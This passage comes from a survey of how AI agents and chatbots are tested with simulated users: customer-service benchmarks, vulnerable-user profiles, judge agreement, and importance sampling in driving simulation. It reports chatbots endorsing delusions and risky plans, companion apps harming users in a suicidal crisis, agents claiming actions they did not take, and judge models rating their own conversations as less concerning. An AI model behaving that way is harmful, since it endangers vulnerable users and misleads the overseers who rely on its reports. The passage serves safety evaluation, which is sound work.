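The last two scores in the index measure how well the simulator predicts the agent's success on easy and hard tasks, and how closely the model's survey answers match people's. GPT-5.1, for example, rated the agent as far more human-like than the participants did, but rated it slightly lower on whether it had completed the task.

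The index is the plain average of the six scores. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0

The three groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below the much weaker GPT-4o mini at 72.1.

The index has some serious gaps for safety testing. It mostly compares averages, so a simulator could score well even if its simulated customers hardly differed from one another. For example, it would get full marks for politeness if every simulated customer were polite in exactly 15.3% of messages.

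The index also gives little weight to predicting the agent's success. GPT-3.5 Turbo was much worse at this than people, with a calibration error (explained below) of 0.339 compared with 0.081. This lowered its index by only (33.9 − 8.1) / 6 = 4.3 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted the agent's success as well as one group of people predicted another's, yet its index was only 60.3. A tester who mainly wants an accurate success rate should look at the calibration error separately, and Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the components alongside the total.

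The behavioral part of the index also appears to miss serious faults. A different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), deliberately introduced faults into simulated users working with agents on software, designs and documents, then tested whether various measures of realism scored the faulty groups lower (*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*). When every user in the faulty group was told to approve broken work, the behavioral index rated the normal group higher only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. When users stated all their requirements at the start, a habit the index is supposed to detect, the figure was 61%.

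These tasks differed from customer service, and Zhou, Hsu and colleagues were introducing a rival measure. Their own comparison of groups did not penalize users who left too early. Still, a simulated supervisor who approves broken work would make an unsafe agent look safe, and a tester could not rely on the index to detect this.

### Telling the model to act like a person

In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues used a new prompt to describe the differences to GPT-5 mini and ask it to correct them. They told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back, and show frustration after errors.

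| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that switch approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

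The simulated customers became less polite and held back more information, as people do. But they expressed about twice as much uncertainty as people and showed less emotion, even though the prompt asked for frustration. The index fell by more than six points, mostly because the score for reactions to errors dropped from 73.6 to 50.1.

Part of that drop may be noise. If the customer sends about eight messages per conversation, 50 conversations contain about 400 messages, so the number of emotional messages fell from about five to about three. That is enough to reduce the score for this feature from 100 to 70. The increase in calibration error is also based on only 50 tasks. Zhou and colleagues call the experiment small and do not conclude that prompting cannot work. Still, the experiment gives testers a reason to measure all features of the conversation again after changing a prompt, including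 those they did not mean to change.

### Calibration error

A simulation can give the right overall success rate but the wrong difficulty for individual tasks. Seshadri and colleagues therefore compared people and simulated customers at each level of difficulty. They used GPT-4o as both agent and customer, ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times, and sorted the tasks by the agent's number of successes, from zero to five. They picked three tasks from each of these six levels.

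The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Nearly every group had about 40 people, and each person attempted four tasks. Seshadri and colleagues removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions and asked people to behave naturally.

The *calibration error* is the average distance between the two success rates:

calibration error = Σ *q*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

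Here *h*ᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level *i*, *s*ᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and *q*ᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level, which is about one sixth. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. This level therefore adds

1/6 × |30.8 − 0| = 5.1 points

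At the 60% level, the agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people, which adds 1/6 × 21.0 = 3.5 points to the total error. These two levels account for more than half of the 15.1-point total for US participants. Zhou and colleagues report the same measure as a fraction, so 15.1 points would be 0.151.

The agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with US participants. The difference is less than five points because the simulation understated success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderate ones, and these errors largely offset each other.

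The result for the hardest tasks is partly an artifact, because Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to measure the simulated success rates. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The agent was probably just unlucky on some of the tasks at the 0% level, and would have succeeded a few times in new runs. Luck is a poor explanation for the overstatement at the 60% level. The agent averaged 67.8% over all the shop tasks, so new runs would, if anything, tend to raise the simulated rate and widen the gap with people.

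A calibration error of zero is also an unrealistic target, because Zhou and colleagues found an error of about eight points even when they compared groups of people with one another. They avoided the selection problem by sorting tasks by the agent's average success with all the simulators, so a task's level did not depend on a few runs with one simulator.

### Dialect, age and country

Seshadri and colleagues divided the US participants by age and by dialect: Standard American English (SAE) or African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

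| Age | Success, SAE | Success, AAVE | Calibration error, SAE | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The overall 11-point gap in success remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers.

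The cause is harder to determine. Seshadri and colleagues kept only White participants who mostly spoke SAE and Black participants who mostly spoke AAVE, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of race or other differences between the groups. Participants also classified their own everyday English, and they may have typed something closer to standard English to a shop's chatbot. One clue is that the agent more often took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, with AAVE speakers (39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2% for SAE speakers).

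The simulated customers predicted success less well for speakers of AAVE, partly because the simulation had only one set of customers and therefore one set of success rates. These averaged 50.0%, which is almost exactly the agent's rate with speakers of SAE but about 11 points too high for speakers of AAVE. A tester who saw only the simulated average could not have known that the agent served one group worse.

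Smaller differences in calibration error mean little, because a group of 40 people who attempt four tasks each provides only about 27 conversations per difficulty level. With so few, chance alone typically moves the success rate at a level by about seven points. Chance variation also affects the comparison between countries. For that comparison, the researchers recruited only people aged 18 to 34. The agent succeeded 46.2% of the time with participants in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and none of these differences was significant.

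Seshadri and colleagues also tried to make the simulated customers fit particular groups. Adding a typical first name and a city to the prompt reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. Limiting polite words reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of AAVE but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of SAE. The limit on polite words also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level, so some of these changes in error probably come from tasks switching levels. A tester who adjusts a prompt to fit one group should check that it has not become worse for another.

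### Changing only the simulated customer

An agent's score depends on which language model plays the customer, as Zhu and colleagues also found. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models may play the role better, or the tasks may have been in their training data.

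Simulated success rates can vary widely depending on which model plays the customer. *CUEing User Simulators* reused 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. With τ-bench's standard prompt, the same agent succeeded 70% of the time when GPT-5.4 mini played the customer, which is 9 points too high, and 40% when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did, which is 21 points too low. Because the error can go in either direction, a tester cannot correct a simulated score by subtracting a standard amount for excessive cooperation.

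### Where the studies agree

Both studies found that the agent did worse on average with people than with simulated customers, and that simulated customers were about two to three times as likely as people to use polite words. The agents' success rates with people, 63.6% and 45.2%, are not directly comparable because the studies used different agents and Seshadri and colleagues chose a harder mix of tasks.

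Zhou and colleagues may have found a larger gap partly because of their mix of tasks. Seshadri and colleagues took the same number of tasks from every difficulty level. GPT-4o succeeded much more often on the complete set of shop tasks, so that set must contain a larger share of easy tasks. Simulation tended to overstate success on easy tasks and understated it only on the hardest ones. If that pattern held across the complete set, including easy tasks in their actual proportion would raise the simulated success rate relative to the real one.

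The studies seem to disagree about message length. Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as too wordy, but Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers averaged 13.4 words per message, within the range of 11 to 15 for the groups of people. Both findings can be right for their own data, and an average shows little about how much message lengths varied.

The studies' disagreement over how often customers cause failures is harder to resolve. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. *CUEing User Simulators* attributes only about 21% of failures to the customer in the human conversations it reused. Those conversations had passed Zhou and colleagues' screening, which probably removed some participants who had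 misread their instructions. They also involved a stronger agent than Seshadri and colleagues' did, and a language model helped assign the blame.

Some of the difference may come from how fault is defined. If a customer forgets to mention a preference and the agent never asks, either could be at fault. In a safety test, it makes sense to count such cases against the agent when a simple question would have prevented the harm, because real customers will keep forgetting things.

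### Why UserLM scores well on coverage and badly here

UserLM, which Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages, had the best behavioral coverage of any single simulator on writing tasks in Mehri and colleagues' comparison, but its User-Sim Index on τ-bench was only 62.0. The gap was wider for HumanLM-opinion, another model trained to imitate users. Its coverage score of 0.247 on coding tasks practically tied with the best general-purpose models, but its User-Sim Index of 46.9 was the lowest of all 31 simulators.

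The two tests require different things of a simulated user. To measure coverage, Mehri and colleagues gave each simulator only a general goal, such as getting help with a piece of code, and let it decide the rest. UserLM was trained on similar summaries. A τ-bench instruction, by contrast, may contain an order number, two exchanges, a preferred payment method and a second choice in case the first is unavailable. The simulated customer has to remember all of this and reveal it correctly.

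Behavior that is realistic in an open conversation can ruin a τ-bench task. In Naous and colleagues' own experiment, UserLM introduced demands that were not part of its goal in 43.8% of conversations. Someone who wants help with a program might well do that. But if a simulated τ-bench customer asks for a return that isn't part of the task, an agent that processes it fails. UserLM also sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the user.

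The agent did worse with all four of the specialized simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study than with people. They attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions rather than to more realistic behavior. *CUEing User Simulators* supports this explanation for UserLM:

| | UserLM | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate | 22% | 61% |
| Share of failures caused by the customer | 75% | 21% |
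| Success rate without failures caused by the customer or the test environment | 70% | 75% |

Out of 100 conversations, UserLM caused about 58 failures (78 × 0.75) and people caused about 8 (39 × 0.21). Excluding those failures, the agent did almost as well with UserLM as with people. UserLM had one of the best coverage scores among simulators of its size in the same study and sounded like a varied group of customers, but it often did not carry out the customer's task.

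A low success rate does not prove that a simulated user is realistic. Naous and colleagues considered their assistant's lower score with UserLM more realistic, but a simulator can also make a test harder by getting its instructions wrong. UserLM is better suited to open-ended requests than to tasks with many exact facts.

### What the comparisons leave out

The participants were real people acting as customers, with no money at stake and goals chosen for them. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated customer in τ-bench cannot decline its goal, because the instruction fixes it. The same was largely true of the participants. A real customer might decide halfway through that the refund is not worth the trouble, or become far angrier about a lost payment than someone pretending to have lost one. The difference between simulated and real customers may therefore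 be larger than either study found.

People also used only one agent in each study. Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that five simulators ranked in nearly the same order on the index, but they still compared the simulators with people who had talked to GPT-5.2. Neither study can therefore show whether simulated customers would pick the same agent as people, which developers need to know when they use simulation to choose between versions of an agent.

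The official score is also a questionable standard. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study, who had acted as the customers, judged 70.6% of the officially failed conversations to be successful and 33% of the official successes to be failures or only partial successes. They were therefore no more likely to judge a conversation successful when it had officially succeeded than when it had officially failed.

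Either the benchmark's score or the participant's judgment may be wrong in a given case. τ-bench accepts only one outcome, so it can reject another acceptable solution, and later audits found faults in some of its tasks and scoring. It also gives credit when an agent correctly refuses a forbidden request, which a customer may not regard as a success. But participants could not inspect the shop's database, so they could leave satisfied if the agent said it had issued a refund when it had actually changed the wrong order. In a safety test, that would be one of the worst outcomes, because nobody would know there was an error to correct.

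Neither study measured harm. An agent scores zero whether it politely gives up or cancels the wrong flight, and it can reveal another customer's address and still complete the task correctly. Even if Zhou and colleagues had checked all 495 conversations for a particular kind of harm and found none, the upper 95% bound on its rate would have been about 0.6%, or 6,000 cases in a million conversations.

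Of the two studies, Seshadri and colleagues' comes closer to measuring harm. It counts the conversations in which the agent took an action that the task did not require. This happened in 5.6% of conversations with simulated customers (about 5 of 90) and in 7.6% to 13.3% of those with real people, depending on the group. With so few simulated cases, the size of the difference is uncertain, and some of the extra actions were probably harmless. But the rate was higher for every group of people, including the groups with which the agent completed the most tasks.

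## Testing with users who are more easily harmed

Suppose two people ask a chatbot, in the same words, how to lose weight without joining a gym. It tells both of them to eat a little less, walk more and weigh themselves every week. This is reasonable advice for most people, but if one of the two is a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, it could cause a relapse. The test can reveal this problem only if the *judge*, the person or model that scores the agent's conduct, knows who the advice is for. Making the simulated user's behavior more realistic would not help, because the two users behaved identically.

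In other cases, a person's vulnerability shows in what they write. Someone in a manic episode may ask the chatbot to approve a reckless plan and keep pressing until it does. The simulated user has to reproduce this behavior, or the test won't expose the chatbot to that pressure.

### Scoring the same advice twice

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge's score changes when the judge knows who is asking. They gathered 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money, had GPT-4o turn those that asked for advice into general questions, and kept 48 questions on eight themes, such as diet and debt. The questions give no personal details.

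To create the user profiles, the researchers recruited people with a postgraduate degree who said they had worked in healthcare or financial advising. For each theme, these participants invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. They described each client and how unsafe advice could hurt that person, then filled in 14 details, including income, debt, health and family. Highly vulnerable clients had to have several problems that made one another worse. The researchers kept the three best profiles at each level, for a total of nine per theme.

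GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing a user profile. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, rated how likely each answer was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be and how good the safeguards were. It then used fixed rules to combine these ratings into a safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It scored the answers once for a generic user and again for particular users whose profiles it could read. The table gives averages over the three chatbots.

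| Advice | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Health | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

For highly vulnerable users, the same text scored about two points lower, which is the difference between "safe" and "somewhat unsafe" on the scale. GPT-5 still scored highest, Gemini second and Claude third in every column for both kinds of advice, though some differences were tiny. A judge without profiles would have been good enough to choose among these three chatbots, but not to decide whether their advice was safe for vulnerable people.

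The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. GPT-4o was told to write questions whose safest answer depends heavily on the person's circumstances, so the drop would probably be smaller for ordinary questions. The judge could also subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with low vulnerability, but only when it had the user's profile. Even if it always subtracted the full point, a drop of about one point would remain. But this rule could explain the whole rise for users with low vulnerability.

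Kempermann and colleagues also did not check the judge's scores against those of human experts, which they call a fundamental limitation. Two cases in *Safe for Whom?* show why such a check matters. In the anorexia case, the chatbot told people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end, after detailed instructions for losing weight. The low score for that answer seems right. In the other case, a gig worker with two children, no savings and $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. The paper faults the chatbot for telling him to put the money in a savings account, which would earn much less than his debt costs. However, the chatbot suggested the account only as a place to keep the money while he decided, and its next step included paying off high-interest debt. A financial adviser might have scored that answer higher than the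 judge did.

Real conversations also look riskier to a judge who knows the user. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored ChatGPT's answers to people in four countries, first in isolation and then against a profile of each user's lasting health information. With the profile, about a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk became high-risk, while only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk. If the shifts in India were in the middle of the reported ranges, the share of high-risk conversations there would rise from 29.3% to about 45%.

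### When users describe their circumstances

Real users often mention their circumstances, and a chatbot can then adapt its advice. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues therefore added one, three or five details from the profile to each question. They ordered the details in two ways. Ten professionals per theme ranked them by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

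The order made little difference because the lists were so similar. For health, the two top fives shared 4.5 details on average. The professionals sometimes disagreed with one another, though. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits, so a tester cannot assume that experts know which facts a user should mention.

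When questions included five details about the user, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4 with a judge that had the full profile. This is the clearest measure of how much the advice improved, because that judge always had the same information about the user. The longer questions also gave a judge without the profile more information, which by itself would bring the two judges' scores closer together.

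The gap between the two scores shrank but did not close. For Claude's answers to highly vulnerable users, it fell from 1.74 to 0.89 points for finance and from 2.22 to 1.44 for health. These figures seem to count differences in either direction, so they would stay above zero even if the two sets of scores had the same average. For GPT-5's financial advice to moderately vulnerable users, for example, the average scores differed by only 0.14 points, but the reported gap was 0.46. Scatter in the judge's scores may therefore explain part of the remaining gap in finance, but the gap in health looks too large for scatter alone to explain.

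*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from context. Eight models that process both images and text scored higher on all five safety dimensions when they had the user's background. However, one of those dimensions is how well the answer is personalized, which a model can hardly do without that background.

People may also disclose less in practice than they said they would in the survey. Someone who is ashamed of a gambling debt may not mention it when asking a question. A tester can account for this by giving the judge the full profile and varying how much of it the simulated user reveals.

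### Thirty profiles and nine chatbots

Kempermann and colleagues tested single answers, but some harm develops over a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) introduces SIM-VAIL, a test for such harm. Three psychiatrists wrote profiles that combine five vulnerabilities with six intents. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which includes a strong fear of abandonment. The intents are to have a belief confirmed, get permission for a risky action, get reassurance that lets the person avoid something, rely emotionally on the chatbot, play down symptoms, and glorify suffering and extreme states.

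Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 users in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation lasted at most ten turns and ended early if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the chatbot's conduct on several scales, including one for concerning behavior, from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Concerning behavior was most severe with psychosis and mania and least severe with OCD. Among the intents, it was worst when users glorified their condition, relied on the chatbot or wanted to do something risky. The combination of condition and intent also mattered. For example, chatbots generally did well with users who had OCD, but less well when those users wanted the chatbot to be their main support or to help with a risky plan. Each combination is a single written profile, so these results may partly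 reflect how the psychiatrists described that combination.

The chatbots also differed in which users they handled badly. Compared with the other chatbots, xAI's Grok models behaved similarly with OCD users but far worse with manic users. A developer who tested only with OCD users would have seen little difference between the chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, and GPT-5 was next at 3.02. Because Claude also played the users, the researchers repeated its test with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Claude's score rose to 1.90, still lower than any other chatbot's in the original test.

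Concerning behavior rose fastest over conversations involving mania and psychosis. To find out what causes the rise, Weilnhammer and colleagues went back to the first seriously concerning reply in about 500 conversations. When they replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one, the chatbot's reply became much safer. When they replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue, its later replies were slightly safer for at least five turns. The user and the chatbot therefore both contribute to the rise, and a simulated user who pushes harder than real people do will make it look steeper.

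As a control, the researchers simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six intents, and the chatbots showed significantly less concerning behavior. They conclude that the risk is specific to vulnerable users. But the healthy users also raised milder topics. Their risky actions included overspending or quitting a job, whereas a user with psychosis might want to confront imagined persecutors. The difference in the chatbots' behavior could therefore come from the users' mental health, their requests, or both. A tester could separate these effects by giving both kinds of user the same request.

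### How well clinicians agree

Twenty-seven doctors checked the automated ratings by reading single exchanges, each a user message and the chatbot's reply, and rating how concerning the reply was. About ten of the doctors named a specialty, and none named psychiatry. The 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, about 100 of which had ratings from at least two doctors.

Two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41, and a doctor's rating correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as another clinician. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each doctor's rating consists of an opinion that doctors share plus independent error. The correlation between two doctors is then the square of each one's correlation with the shared opinion, which must be √0.41, or about 0.64. The judge's correlation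 with the shared opinion would be

0.49 / 0.64 ≈ 0.77

But the shared opinion is hard to measure. The intraclass correlation between doctors was 0.31, so less than a third of the variation in single ratings came from real differences between exchanges. Averaging the ratings of *k* doctors raises this share to 0.31*k* / (1 + 0.31(*k* − 1)). Reaching 80% takes nine doctors per exchange, and most exchanges in this study had only one.

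Adding raters will not help if experts disagree about what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health. They agreed little, with intraclass correlations of 0.087 to 0.295, even after an extensive session to align their standards. The paper attributes this to principled disagreement about how a chatbot should respond. Averaging such ratings can produce a stable score that reflects a compromise none of the psychiatrists would accept.

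Agreement between experts also depends on what they are rating. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts agreed well on how much a reply soothed the user (0.80) but much less on how much it endorsed them (0.40). Endorsement matters in these tests because a chatbot can do harm by affirming a delusion. Testers should therefore report agreement separately for each kind of failure.

The choice of judge also affects the scores. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models rated their own conversations 0.9 points less concerning than other models did. Opus 4.5, which gave the main scores, was not one of the chatbots tested. But Sonnet 4.5 scored the individual turns, including its own, so the low scores it gave itself are somewhat suspect.

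### Companion chatbots at two stages of a crisis

SIM-VAIL accessed the models directly, without the instructions, filters and memory that a company may add to its product. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested finished products through their public interfaces between May and July 2026. It covered eight chatbots: four general assistants, the companion app Replika, and three characters on the companion app Character.AI. A Gemma model played six people in Singapore, aged 13 to 68, at two stages of a suicidal crisis, first with suicidal thoughts but no plan and then with a plan. Each chatbot had ten 20-turn conversations with each person at each stage, 960 in total.

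GPT-5.4 marked the chatbots' replies for nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as endorsing a plan, shaming the user or discouraging professional help. The table gives the average number of marks per conversation for some of the products.

| Product | Suicidal thoughts | Suicidal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 |
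| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

As the danger became more explicit, GPT-5.5 became safer and the companion apps became less safe. A test at only one stage would have missed this. With one of the six people, a 26-year-old woman, the companion apps instead did better at the second stage. She differs from the others in much more than age and sex, so the result does not show that young women are safer with these apps.

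A chatbot could recognize a crisis and still respond harmfully. Grok fully recognized the danger in 85% of its conversations, but 82.5% of them contained at least five harmful behaviors. A judge that rewarded warmth would have missed much of the harm, because the companion apps often listened sympathetically but referred users to crisis services in only 5.4% of first-stage conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants.

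Small differences between the safer products may mean little. GPT-5.4, the judge, marked at least one harmful behavior in 46.7% of Claude Sonnet 5's conversations and 48.3% of GPT-5.5's. If a judge wrongly marks 3% of harmless replies, the chance of at least one false mark in a harmless 20-turn conversation is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Errors at that rate could explain almost all of these cases, but not the 15 or 20 marks per conversation that the companion apps received.

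The study gives no error rate for the judge. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviors but not the marks on the transcripts. Only four of the six accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", the behavior that increased most between the two stages in the companion apps. Liao and colleagues later revised the definitions and recommend repeating the scoring with judges from other companies.

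### Simulated patients and real ones

The main objection to these conversation tests is that the vulnerable users' messages came from language models that had not been fitted to patient records. SIM-VAIL's simulated users also had instructions to steer the chatbot toward failure. The tests may therefore measure how well chatbots respond to a kind of user who exists only in simulations.

*The Average Patient* (2026) lends some support to the objection. Seventeen language models played people with mental health problems and filled in standard questionnaires. On one of these, the PHQ-9, respondents rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Across the questionnaires, the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total score. At high totals on the PHQ-9, nearly all the simulated patients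 reported every symptom apart from suicidal thoughts, whereas many real people with the same totals lacked at least one of these symptoms. Models told to play someone with mild depression had a median PHQ-9 total of 12, which is in the moderate range.

People can imitate a patient much better than these models can. In one experiment, students pretended to have been injured to get money off their tuition. They answered "not at all" to questions about post-traumatic symptoms 90% as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. No model exceeded 37%.

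A simulated user with every symptom may make trouble too easy for the chatbot to spot, because a real person may give only one faint sign of it. This error lowers the failure rate. Instructing the simulated user to provoke failure causes the opposite error, because it makes the chatbot's job harder and raises the rate.

Giving the model a real person's questionnaire answers as private background restored half to two thirds of the variation in interviews. Adding detail to invented personas helped less. But a questionnaire covers symptoms and doesn't show how the person argues with a chatbot. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) notes that simulated patients often don't resist help the way real patients do. Testers need conversations with real patients to calibrate that behavior, but privacy makes these hard to obtain. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*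 (2026) therefore compares simulated patients with actors who play patients, though actors have their own biases.

Weilnhammer and colleagues accept part of the objection, writing that their simulated users are "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients" and that the profiles are meant to stress-test chatbots. Deliberately exposing real people in a psychotic episode to a possibly harmful chatbot would be unethical. They also barred the simulated users from asking directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so that failures would not simply result from obviously forbidden requests. The doctors rated 80% of the user messages as broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% as clearly artificial.

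The doctors judged one message at a time, so their ratings do not show whether the users as a group were too alike or too persistent. Liao and colleagues had mental health practitioners review their personas and prompts. This kind of review can catch implausible characters, but it does not show how common people like the personas are. The researchers suggest comparing the results with transcripts from real crisis services.

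Weilnhammer and colleagues also call their results a "risk floor", since 30 profiles cannot cover every way a chatbot might fail. The term is reasonable for the range of failures, because real conversations may contain others, but the results do not set a minimum for how often failures happen. People who are not trying to provoke a chatbot may see these failures less often than the simulated users did.

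### From bad replies to harm

To estimate how often a chatbot harms a certain kind of user, a tester needs three quantities:

harm per conversation = share of conversations with such users × chance of a bad reply to them × chance that a bad reply harms them

As an invented example, suppose manic users account for 1% of conversations, the chatbot endorses a reckless plan in 30% of those, and one endorsement in 50 leads to serious harm. The chatbot then causes 60 serious harms per million conversations. If real users press less hard than simulated ones and get an endorsement only 3% of the time, the figure is 6. The tests described here measure only the endorsement rate, and their simulated users may be unlike real patients. Even if the results were correctly reweighted to reflect how common manic users are, the tests still couldn't show how often an endorsement leads to harm, because simulated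 users can't be harmed.

This kind of test can still show that a chatbot fails with a particular profile, and developers can act on that without knowing how common such users are. To find these failures, they should look at individual conversations as well as averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 1.02 in SIM-VAIL is almost the best possible score, yet in at least two of its 90 conversations it gave a reply that the judge rated 7 or higher for concerning behavior.

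## Including rare and dangerous human behavior with the right weight

Suppose a driving agent crashes three times in every million miles. A tester needs roughly 100 crashes to estimate that rate to within about 20%, and collecting them takes 33 million miles if the simulated drivers behave as people normally do. The tester might collect 100 crashes in an afternoon by having another car cut in front of the agent in every run. But real drivers seldom cut in like that, so the count would not measure how often the agent will crash on the road.

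*Importance sampling* avoids this problem. The tester simulates dangerous behavior far more often than it really happens, then counts each resulting failure as a fraction of a failure to correct for the added frequency.

### Weighting the failures

The overall risk is the sum of each kind of person's real share *w* times the agent's failure rate *f* with them. Multiplying and dividing each term by *v*, the kind's share in the test, changes nothing:

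*R* = Σ *wf* = Σ *v* × (*w*/*v*) × *f*

The right-hand side describes a test that draws each kind of person in share *v* and counts each failure as *w*/*v* failures. The ratio *w*/*v* is the *likelihood ratio*, or importance weight.

The example service agent fails with 1% of clear users, 5% of terse ones and 30% of hostile ones. The tester runs 10,000 conversations, half of them with hostile users.

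| Kind of user | Real share | Share in the test | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 20% | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Terse | 30% | 30% | 1 | 150 | 150 |
| Hostile | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 1,500 | 300 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 1,670 | 510 |

The unweighted failure rate is 16.7%. The weighted one is 510/10,000, or 5.1%, which is the true risk.

The method gains little here because hostile users are common enough to appear in an ordinary sample. Its standard error is 0.19 points, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary sample of the same size. The gain is much larger for rare users. Suppose one user in 10,000 is of a type that the agent harms in half of their conversations, and that it harms no one else. An ordinary sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about one such user. If the tester assigns half of the 10,000 conversations to such users, each harm gets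 a weight of 0.0002, and the estimate is 5 harms per 100,000 conversations, give or take 2%. Ordinary sampling would need about 67 million conversations to be as precise.

The result depends on the real-world shares that the tester assumes. If the true shares were 50%, 30% and 20%, the risk would be 8.0%, but a tester who assumed 60%, 30% and 10% would report 5.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.7% to 5.5%. The tester could correct this without running new conversations, because weights of 2.5, 1 and 0.4 turn the same failures into 8.0%. However, the tester could not tell from the test results that the assumed shares were wrong.

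### Probabilities for every move

Danger in traffic often comes from what a driver does at a particular moment, so testers need weights for single actions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to assign them that independent testers can use without knowing how the car's software works.

The starting point is a *naturalistic driving environment*, which is simulated traffic in which each action is about as likely as on real roads. A run consists of a starting situation and everything the surrounding drivers then do. Its probability is the probability of the starting situation multiplied by the probability of the drivers' actions at each step, given the situation at that step.

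Liu and colleagues get these probabilities with a method that Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*. Yan and colleagues simulated a highway using about 8,200 hours of recorded driving. They counted how often drivers accelerated or braked by each amount for each combination of speed, gap and closing speed, and made similar tables for lane changes. At every step, the program looks up a car's current situation in the tables and picks an action at random, weighted by those frequencies.

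Small errors in the tables build up over a run, as they do in learned traffic models. If the car ahead of the agent varies its speed slightly less than real drivers do, very short gaps may almost never occur after a few steps, and the simulation will understate the crash rate. Yan and colleagues therefore adjust the tables to keep long simulations close to the recorded distributions.

### Adding human error

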